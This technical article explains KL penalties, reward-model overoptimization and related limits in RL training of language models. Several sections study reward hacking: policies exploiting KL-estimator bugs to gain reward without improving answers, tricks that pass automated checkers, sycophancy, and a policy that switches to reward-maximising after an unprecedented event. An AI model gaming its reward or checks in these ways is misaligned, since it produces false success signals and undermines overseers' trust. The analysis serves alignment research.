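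They compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game, using random network distillation as the exploration reward. An agent trained with a constant exploration weight had a 0.49 probability of outscoring one trained on the task reward alone, so exploration helped about as often as it hurt. With EIPO the probability was 0.65. Fading the exploration reward did better than keeping it constant, but EIPO had a 0.59 probability of outscoring fading. One reason may be that exploration is useful at different times in different games. In most games EIPO shifted towards the task reward during training, but in Carnival it shifted towards exploration near the end, and the score jumped.

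EIPO's advantage came mainly from games where exploration is a distraction. In games where novelty rewards help, its average score was slightly higher than the scores from constant or fading rewards, but the difference was far smaller than the uncertainty. Its gains were also less consistent when it was used with another kind of curiosity reward.

In practice, EIPO doesn't have the guarantee that its condition suggests, because the condition protects only as much task performance as the second policy has already learned. If the second policy has found no reward, any policy meets the condition. This is useful early in a hard game, when the agent should explore freely.

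### Before training reaches the best policy

A guarantee that the best policy stays the same does not cover how the agent behaves while it is learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the agent's initial value estimates. A good potential therefore lets the agent start with more accurate estimates, but if the potential is bad, the agent must correct the resulting errors through experience.

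Suppose an agent can leave safely for 0 points or step onto a ledge, from which it always falls and loses 10. It chooses the action with the higher estimated value, and after each experience it moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the observed result. If all its estimates start at zero and there is no discounting, it falls at most twice. If the designer gives the ledge a potential of 40, an agent that steps onto it once will fall 26 times before it learns to leave. Leaving is the best policy in both cases, so the theorem still holds.

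The theorem does help when training stops slightly short of the best policy. As Klassen notes, a potential shifts the value of every policy equally, so a policy within 5 points of the best on the shaped reward is also within 5 points on the task. But there is no guarantee that training will get that close, or that the added reward will speed it up. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based rewards made learning only marginally faster on a humanoid robot, though their size mattered much less than the size of ordinary shaping rewards.

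For potentials that grow with experience, the guarantee for ordinary reinforcement learning holds only after some point in training, and the proof doesn't establish when that is. If training stops earlier, even the policy that is best for the combined reward may perform poorly on the task.

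## What does a KL penalty reward a language model for doing?

Unlike a potential-based reward, a KL penalty changes which behaviour is best. For language models, an exact formula describes the change.

Training from human feedback maximises the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, even if thousands of others were nearly as good. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would happen even if the scores matched human preferences perfectly.

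### The best policy

For a prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

where π₀ is the reference model and y is a complete answer. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β E_π[log(π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

The inner denominator gives every answer a weight, but the weights don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a policy:

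π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The model can't affect the first term. The second term is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form to describe training as matching a target distribution.

Z cancels in the ratio of any two answers' probabilities, so the odds between them equal their odds under the reference model times exp(score difference/β). At β = 0.1, a score one point higher multiplies an answer's odds against the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

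### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π* as the posterior.

One way to sample exactly from π* is to draw an answer from the reference model, keep it with probability exp(r/β), and otherwise discard it and draw again. Here r is the score after subtracting a constant so that the highest score is 0, which leaves π* unchanged. At β = 0.1, an answer 0.1 points below the best is kept 37 per cent of the times it is drawn, and an answer one point below is kept about once in 22,000 times. A lower β reduces the chance of keeping any answer that scores below the best.

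On this view, choosing a target distribution and training a network to approximate it are separate problems, and either can go wrong. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. The prior is also odd, because it measures how often the reference model writes an answer, not how likely the answer is to be good.

Trained models don't necessarily reach π*. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest reward possible at each level of divergence, using only samples from the reference model. PPO and GRPO fell well short of that limit on a safety task and a summarisation task. Drawing several answers from the reference model and keeping the highest-scoring one came close to it.

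### A one-in-a-million answer

Suppose the reference model gives a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 point above all the ordinary answers, which score the same. The best policy then depends on β as follows:

| β | Factor by which the odds rise | Frequency of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% |
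| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

At β = 0.2, a tester who reads 1,000 answers has an 86 per cent chance of seeing no bad ones, but at β = 0.05 nearly every answer is bad. Rare bad behaviour can therefore stay hidden until a small change in β reveals it. Rescaling the reward has the same effect, so switching to a reward model whose scores are twice as far apart is equivalent to halving β.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) states that, in general, a rare behaviour overtakes a common one when its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities. Here the reward advantage is 1 and the log is 13.8, so the rare behaviour overtakes the common one when β falls below 1/13.8, or about 0.072.

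Rare good behaviour stays hidden in the same way. *SAGE* (2026) proves that if rewards lie between 0 and R, and the reference model earns a nonzero reward with probability p, the best policy can move at most (exp(R/β) − 1)p of its probability away from the reference model's answers. With the numbers above, the limit is 2.2 per cent at β = 0.1, even if the one-in-a-million answer is a correct proof. At β = 0.05 the formula gives 485, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

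Training may also fail to find such an answer. A run that samples 100,000 answers to the prompt has a 90 per cent chance of never producing it. But this isn't reliable protection, because training could move towards the bad answer in steps, through milder versions that may be more common.

Choosing β can be difficult in practice too. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tried training a language model with a fixed penalty weight. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the weight enough to prevent this, the model never learned to earn reward. They instead gave it a fixed divergence budget for each episode.

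### What the penalty favours by itself

If every answer has the same score, the best policy is the reference model, including its faults. Suppose the reference model repeats a popular misconception nine times as often as it gives the correct answer. If the reward model scores both equally, the trained model should keep the same nine-to-one ratio. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the correct answer must score 0.22 points higher to become as common as the misconception, and 0.44 points higher to become nine times as common.

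Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the KL penalty is largest when the trained model often writes text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Dropping one of two equally common answers adds only log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence, so the penalty does less to prevent a loss of variety.

It also matters how the model spreads its departures over an answer. The log-ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens:

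log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) = Σₜ log(π(yₜ|x, y₍<t₎) / π₀(yₜ|x, y₍<t₎))

Suppose the trained model always opens with an insulting phrase that the reference model would use once in 1,000 answers, and then continues exactly as the reference model would. The opening adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the KL divergence. The rest adds nothing, but it may well be insulting too, because the reference model tends to continue in the style of the text so far. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the divergence averages 0.007 nats per token. A model that instead diverged by 0.05 nats at every token would accumulate 50 nats. The penalty therefore favours a large early departure, followed by text that the reference model would be likely to write, over small departures throughout the answer.

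For this reason, Cohen and colleagues (2024) advise designers to look at the total divergence rather than the average per token. Their model used much of its KL budget in its first few replies, switching to a pattern that it could then maintain with very little further divergence.

Larger experiments show a similar concentration, but the KL penalty isn't its only cause. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a model with 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The model's predictions barely changed at more than 98 per cent of token positions after training with SimpleRL, and at more than 83 per cent after training with DAPO. In both cases the average change was largest near the start of an answer, even though DAPO uses no KL penalty. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) also found the largest divergence in the early tokens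 of a model trained directly on human comparisons, and suggests that the preference signal is concentrated there.

### Charging early tokens for later text

Only a KL penalty in the reward penalizes the insulting phrase for the text that follows it. If an answer has three tokens with log-ratios of 0.1, 3 and 2 nats, this penalty counts all 5.1 nats against the first token. A token-by-token penalty in the loss, the quantity that each update reduces, counts only 0.1 against it.

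For long answers, Zhang and Ba recommend putting the KL penalty in the loss. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that doing so leaves out part of the objective's true gradient, because an early token changes which later tokens the model is likely to write.

With GRPO, moving the KL penalty into the reward also means that β no longer controls the penalty's strength when every answer in a group earns the same task reward. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and receive a reward of 1, so the task reward alone gives the model nothing to learn. Subtracting KL penalties of 0.01, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.03 before the normalisation gives a standard deviation of 0.01, so the normalised rewards are +1, +1,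 −1 and −1. A β one hundred times smaller would give the same result, apart from the effect of any small constant in the software that prevents division by zero.

Yao and colleagues avoid this by normalising the task reward first and then penalising each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. In their main experiment with a large model, the model was more likely to solve a mathematics problem at least once in 16 attempts than it was with a penalty in the loss. It also stayed closer to the reference model and kept more entropy. Training collapsed when they put the penalty into the reward before normalisation.

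### Estimating the penalty

There are far too many possible answers to calculate the KL divergence exactly, so training estimates it from the tokens that the model samples. Two common estimators for a single token are

k1 = log(π/π₀)

k3 = π₀/π − 1 − log(π₀/π)

where π and π₀ are the probabilities of the sampled token under the trained model and the reference model. Suppose only two tokens are possible:

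| Sampled token | Trained model | Reference model | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 25% | 1.28 | 0.56 |
| B | 10% | 75% | −2.01 | 4.49 |
| Average over samples | | | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both estimators average to the true divergence of 0.95 nats. The k1 estimate is sometimes negative, while k3 never is. Replacing the negative values of k1 with zero would raise its average to 1.15. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) warns against this because it biases the estimate.

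A correct average doesn't guarantee a correct update. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that software which differentiates an estimate in the loss may not enforce the intended penalty. The two-token example shows how each arrangement behaves:

- With k1 in the reward, the model pays 1.28 for choosing A and receives 2.01 for choosing B. This pushes it back towards the reference model by the right amount on average.
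- With k1 in the loss, each update makes whichever token the model sampled less likely. The model samples A nine times as often, but each push against A is one-ninth as strong, so the pushes cancel. The penalty adds noise and nothing else.
- With k3 in the reward, the model pays 0.56 for A and 4.49 for B. It therefore learns to avoid B, the token that the reference model prefers, and moves further away.
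- With k3 in the loss, each update brings the two models' probabilities for the sampled token closer together. The direction is right, but the strength is that of the KL divergence taken in the opposite order.

*A Comedy of Estimators* tested all four on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable for some values of β, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was stable only at 0.1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value of β. The paper suggests that bias and variance caused the collapse. The two-token example raises a more specific possibility, that the supposed penalty was rewarding the model for moving away from the reference model.

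The other two arrangements were stable, but k1 in the reward gave better results than k3 in the loss, the usual choice with GRPO. At β = 0.05, the relative gains were about 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science questions for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and about 16 and 4 per cent for Llama. The researchers couldn't explain the difference from their measurements of entropy and divergence. Answers in these runs had at most 1,024 tokens, so the results don't show whether Zhang and Ba are right about much longer ones.

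Whether the penalty helped depended on the training set-up. A weaker penalty (lower β) gave better scores, and on a test of reasoning about computer code, training without any penalty worked best. But when the model learned from answers written by outdated copies of itself, which is common in large training runs, training without a penalty was unstable. Adding the penalty in either of the two sound arrangements stabilised it.

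k3 in the loss isn't stable everywhere. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that it caused instability in language models that fill in many tokens in parallel. With k1 in the loss, the measured divergence in those models plunged below zero as they drifted without restraint. The paper recommends a third estimator, k2, which is half the square of k1 and gives the correct gradient in the loss for these models.

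### When the measured penalty pays the model

The true KL divergence is never negative, but its estimate is reliable only if the sampled tokens come from the same distribution that the formula uses. Many text generators alter the distribution before sampling. If the reward includes the k1 estimate, the model can then earn reward by making that estimate negative.

A forced minimum length is one way this can happen. Suppose the software forbids the marker that ends an answer until the answer has 20 tokens. At each step, the reference model gives the marker a probability of 10 per cent and shares the other 90 per cent among ordinary tokens. The trained model learns to give the marker 99 per cent and to share the remaining 1 per cent among ordinary tokens in the same proportions. Because the software blocks the marker, the first 20 tokens are just as they would have been. But for each of them

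k1 = log(0.01/0.90) ≈ −4.5

At β = 0.1, the model gains 0.45 points per token, or 9 points over the 20 tokens, without improving the answer. The true divergence between the two models at each step is 2.2 nats, so a correct penalty would have reduced the model's reward.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, part of the documentation for its reinforcement learning library TRL, warns about this problem and notes that exploiting such a bug can be much easier for a model than learning the task. It says that in the minimum-length case the model makes the end marker unlikely, but that would raise the estimate. The estimate goes negative when the model makes the marker likely.

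The FAQ's other example is top-k sampling, where the software chooses only among the k most likely tokens. If k is 1, it always picks the most likely token. A model that gives this token a probability of 30 per cent, where the reference model gives it 60 per cent, produces the same text but receives a credit of log 2, or 0.69 nats, each time. Hugging Face recommends sampling from the model's full distribution during training, with no minimum length, and keeping the measured divergence between 0 and 10.

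Switching to k3 prevents negative estimates but doesn't make them accurate. PyTorch's documentation page for its implementation, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, notes that the estimate is no longer a KL divergence if the tokens come from another source. In the minimum-length example, k3 is about 84.5 nats per token, nearly 40 times the true value.

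## Does a KL penalty stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward?

A KL penalty limits how far a model can exploit a flawed reward, but it penalizes an improvement as much as an exploit if both are equally unlikely under the reference model. How much protection it gives depends on the errors in the reward.

### A reward model in place of people

To measure exploitation, researchers need to know the true reward, but paying people to judge every answer is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

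The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The gain peaks when log d = a/b − 1, so if a/b were 3, the peak would come at about 55 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

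Those runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but not the gold score. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

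Stopping early helps only if the designer knows when to stop, and the proxy score doesn't show when the true reward peaks. Choosing a good KL penalty coefficient, β, therefore requires a separate measure of the true reward. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, a designer with such a measure could have done as well by stopping an unpenalised run at the right time.

### How much divergence a reward can support

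Later work describes the trade-off more exactly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, for the best policy π* at penalty weight β, the gain in the reward being optimised is

E_π*[r] − E_π₀[r] = β [KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π*)]

This follows from the formula for the best policy, which gives log(π*/π₀) = r/β − log Z. Z cancels when we average both sides under π*, then under π₀, and subtract. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain is σ√(2 KL), so doubling it requires four times the divergence.

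This limit applies to whatever reward the training uses, flawed or not, so an algorithm that came closer to it than PPO and GRPO do might simply exploit the flaws more efficiently. For the true reward, the paper gives a different formula:

change in true reward = Cov_π₀(r_true, exp(r/β)/Z)

The covariance is over the reference model's answers, so the true reward rises if answers with higher proxy scores tend to be better. But the weights grow exponentially with the proxy score, so at low β a few answers with very high scores can determine whether it rises.

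Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging n reward models brings the true reward closer to what a perfect reward model would have achieved, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Using four times as many models halves the shortfall. But the theorem assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average. If every model overrates long answers, the average will too.

More data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified case in which the answers' true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

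σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the data can't support any further gain. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises that point by only log 500, or 6.2 nats.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward grew roughly as √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from the reference model instead of training a model by reinforcement learning, so they did not retest Gao and colleagues' finding about the penalty.

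Checking a reward model on ordinary answers can give false confidence. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward model that overrates a few rare bad outputs. Suppose the reference model produces a bad output once in 1,000 times, and the reward model scores it 1 point above the good outputs when it should score it 1 point below. The reward model's mean squared error on samples from the reference model is only 0.004. But with a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the policy that maximises the penalised reward produces bad outputs 96 per cent of the time.

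Dandapanthula and colleagues suggest asking experts to label outputs that a model might produce after training against the judge or a slightly different version of it. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with labels on the reference model's ordinary outputs did not.

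### Errors with heavy tails

In these examples, a small enough divergence keeps the damage small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this fails if the reward's errors have a heavy tail. An error X has a heavy tail if

e^(ct) Pr(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every c > 0

The error in a reward is heavy-tailed if its probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as in a bell curve.

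Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Under the reference model, an error above a million then happens once in 10¹² answers. If a new policy produces such errors once in 100,000 answers, they add at least 10⁻⁵ × 10⁶ = 10 points to its average reward. The divergence is only

10⁻⁵ log(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) + (1 − 10⁻⁵) log(1 − 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.00015 nats

leaving out a negligible term. Even at β = 100, the penalty is just 0.015 points. With errors above a billion, the same gain takes about 0.0000002 nats. If the error instead follows a standard bell curve, a gain of 10 points takes at least 10²/2 = 50 nats.

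Kwa and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with every heavy-tailed reward that has a finite average. For any target reward and any divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within that divergence. If the true value of the answers has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change it, so the policy is no better than the reference model. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With these rewards, the sum Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists.

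They also prove that weakening the penalty eventually helps in some cases, even though the reward is flawed. This holds when the proxy reward is the true value plus an independent error, both the true value and the error have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. The true value of the best policy then grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The favourable result requires the reward model's error to be independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true quality but varies only for answers of middling quality. The highest proxy scores then go mostly to middling answers with large positive errors, and selecting for even higher scores does not keep raising true quality.

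The unfavourable result shows that bad policies exist, but training is unlikely to sample an error that occurs once in 10¹² answers. Less extreme errors are easier to find, and exploiting them still adds little KL divergence. A reward error above 1,000 occurs once in a million answers, so a run that samples 10 million answers would produce about ten. Raising their frequency to 1 per cent adds at least 10 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats.

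### Are real rewards heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The Llama texts are the more relevant test, because the theorem concerns answers from the reference model.

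Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but Llama would write it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would diverge by

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.35 nats

and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. This exploit was very expensive, the opposite of what a heavy tail would allow. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, however, so it could have missed better ones.

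If reward models have light tails, something else must explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true value, meaning that the features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse. Light tails therefore prevent a model from earning unlimited reward at almost no KL divergence, but they don't prevent ordinary reward hacking as the divergence grows.

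The result for two reward models may not apply to other sources of reward. A trading agent rewarded with its profit has a heavy-tailed reward, because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Even a reward model can produce extreme scores under direct attack. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a language model to find token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier, and a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell. But these scores were for the trained attacker's outputs, whereas the catastrophic Goodhart theorem requires a heavy tail under the reference model.

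Many current rewards have fixed limits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three main sources of reward: reward models trained on human preferences, AI judges, and programs that check answers. A checker that gives 0 or 1 can't produce heavy-tailed rewards, and neither can a judge that marks out of ten. But a model can still exploit a judge's biases, or guess the correct answer and then make up the reasoning.

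### Pass-or-fail rewards

When a checker supplies the reward, the KL penalty doesn't distinguish a real solution from a trick that also passes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers. Suppose the reference model solves a problem properly once in 1,000 attempts and tricks the checker once in 100. Tricks then stay ten times as common as real solutions, whatever the value of β. At low β, nearly every answer passes, and 91 per cent of the passing answers are tricks. Raising β reduces the number of tricks only by bringing back answers that fail.

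*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states that the penalty limits how much a policy changes, but not in which direction. Hacking is sure to stay rare only if it is rare in the reference model and the policy's divergence from that model is small. If the reference model uses a trick once in a million answers, a divergence of 1 nat allows the policy to use it in up to 9.5 per cent of answers. A divergence of 10 nats, the top of the range that Hugging Face recommends, allows up to 76 per cent.

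A very weak KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking in an experiment by Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that contained a loophole, with β fixed at 0.001. The proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. At that β, one point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty had almost no influence on the choice between passing and failing.

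Deng and colleagues had more success by restricting the updates themselves. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples, identified the main directions in which its parameters moved, and then restricted reinforcement learning to those directions. The true reward stayed above 0.5 after two passes.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) varied the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty kept the model's outputs more like human writing but limited the gain in reward, and removing the penalty had the opposite effects. This comparison doesn't show how much hacking a stronger penalty prevents. The paper's own method adds a learned reward for resembling human demonstrations. On a task where models could manipulate their own evaluation, this method came close to the accuracy of training on the true reward, with very little hacking, even though 10 per cent of the demonstrations contained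 hacks.

### Bounding the reward

The simplest protection against heavy tails is to limit the reward. If every reward lies between 0 and R, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain to R√(KL/2). With rewards capped at 10, a divergence of 0.00015 nats can add at most 0.09 points, compared with at least 10 in the earlier example. The designer has to limit the reward for each answer. Kwa and colleagues show that limiting only the average reward doesn't work, because a policy can still reach a high average through rare, enormous errors with almost no divergence.

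A limit on the reward can also introduce a flaw. If a trading agent's reward stops changing beyond a loss of $10,000, the agent has no reason to prefer losing $10,000 to losing $10 million. A limit also doesn't help with exploits inside the permitted range, such as tricking a pass-or-fail checker.

### Penalising large increases in probability

Another approach keeps the reward and changes how training measures divergence. The Rényi divergence of order α is

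D_α(π‖π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_π[(π/π₀)^(α−1)]

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and higher orders put more weight on answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the example with errors above a million, the policy multiplied the probability of such errors by 10⁷. Its KL divergence was 0.00015 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is log 101, or 4.6 nats. Getting the same gain from errors above a billion would lower the KL divergence but not the Rényi divergence of order 2.

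Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the gain in reward finite when the probability of an error above t shrinks roughly as exp(−t^θ) for some θ above 0. This condition covers many heavy tails, but the bound on the gain can be loose. At θ = 0.5, the bound grows with the square of the divergence.

The theorem doesn't cover cases where the probability of an error larger than t shrinks as slowly as 1/t². Hölder's inequality still bounds the gain from such errors if the Rényi order is above 2. At order 2, a policy can gain without limit by spreading its extra probability over errors of many sizes, though the gain grows extremely slowly. A Rényi limit also reduces variety. Unless the limit is so loose that the policy can use only top-scoring answers, the best policy gives zero probability to every answer below some threshold score and multiplies the probability of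 each remaining answer by a factor proportional to a power of its distance above the threshold.

Their experiments used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and made the reward's tail heavier by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, whereas with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it usually rose and levelled off. The penalty weight was 1 throughout, but for any given policy a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a stronger penalty rather than from the change of divergence.

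*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) penalises the chi-squared divergence, which gives the Rényi divergence of order 2 through D₂ = log(1 + χ²). The penalty covers both the situations the agent visits and its actions there. In the paper's driving example, a policy that exploits the reward stops on a motorway on-ramp and stays there. Human drivers often brake but hardly ever remain stopped on an on-ramp, so the exploit is easier to detect by comparing visited situations than by comparing actions alone. Including situations matters less for a language model, because its situation already includes all the text so far.

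If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of c under the reference policy, their theorem guarantees that

true gain ≥ (1/c) [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) χ²)]

with each gain in standard deviations of its own reward. For example, with c = 0.6 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.33. A proxy gain of 0.8 or less guarantees no improvement. Unlike the other limits, this one concerns the true reward, but the designer must know the correlation, and estimating it requires some measurements of the true reward. The designer must also estimate how often each policy visits each situation.

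### Choosing from the top few per cent

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent designed to stop short of maximising its reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with maximising, using the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one in proportion to its probability under the reference policy.

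A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If the reference policy causes an average harm of h, the quantilizer therefore causes an average harm of at most h/q, however wrong the proxy reward is. This bound is useful only if the designer can accept 1/q times the reference policy's harm.

The different limits can be compared on a bad answer that the reference model gives once in a million times. Suppose the designer sets each limit at log 100, or 4.6 nats, which corresponds to q = 1 per cent:

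| Limit | Highest possible frequency of the bad answer |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 38% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1% |
| Quantilizer choosing from the top 1% | 0.01% |

If we draw 100 answers from the reference model and keep the highest-scoring one, the probability of ending up with the bad answer is also at most 0.01 per cent, because it has only 100 chances to appear. The same limits apply to equally rare good answers, such as a correct proof.

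The guarantee also weakens if the agent applies the rule to each decision separately. After three decisions at q = 1 per cent, a harmful sequence can be 100³ (a million) times as likely as under the reference policy. To keep the original guarantee, the agent has to rank whole sequences of actions, which is much harder when the task is long.

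## What goes wrong when the reference model only imitates people we trust?

KL limits, Rényi limits and quantilizers all keep an agent close to a reference policy, so they are only as safe as that policy. Ideally the reference would be a person the designers trust, but for language models it is usually a network trained to predict human text. Cohen and colleagues (2024) show that an agent can stay close to such an imitator while doing things that the people it imitates would never do. According to Lambert's textbook, most training on human feedback used a KL distance from a reference model as of 2026, so the problem is still current.

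### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, and an imitator presses it with probability 1 per cent. This is a very good imitation, because KL(person‖imitator) is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it presses the button once in 100 times on average and the person never does. With a KL budget of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, measured from the imitator, an agent can press the button every time.

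Cohen and colleagues use a two-outcome example of this kind to show that an agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the person. Training an imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small, and the penalty limits KL(agent‖imitator). The designer cares about KL(agent‖person), which can be infinite even when the other two are tiny. A better imitator increases the penalty for pressing but doesn't rule it out. If the imitator gives pressing a probability of one in a million, the KL penalty for pressing every time is 13.8 nats.

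### Why simple behaviour is cheap

An imitator can't rule out an action in a situation where it has never seen a person act. Cohen and colleagues argue that, among the behaviours it can't rule out, it gives the simple ones most of the probability, and that maximising reward is simple. Reinforcement learning can then find a behaviour that the imitator treats as unlikely but possible, and make it common.

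The proof is for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Here the data are a long record of what trusted people did. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight, and Bayes' rule then reduces the weight of programs that predict badly.

Take any program that predicts these people well, and write a second one that behaves identically until some event E happens, then switches to maximising reward. The second program needs Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward, a target score and the switch itself. If E has never happened, the two programs have made the same predictions about everything in the record, so none of that data can favour one over the other. When E does happen, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the hypothesis that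 people will now start maximising reward. For every sequence of actions a that could follow,

imitator(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π(a)

where π is the reward-maximising policy, and so

KL(π‖imitator) ≤ Δ log 2

The theorem therefore guarantees that after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum expected reward while its total KL divergence from the reference model is limited by the length of a short piece of code. If that length, Δ, is 20 bits, the divergence is at most 13.9 nats. The limit is the same however long the agent goes on maximising reward and however well the people in the record behaved. The agent can imitate those people without adding to the divergence until such an event occurs.

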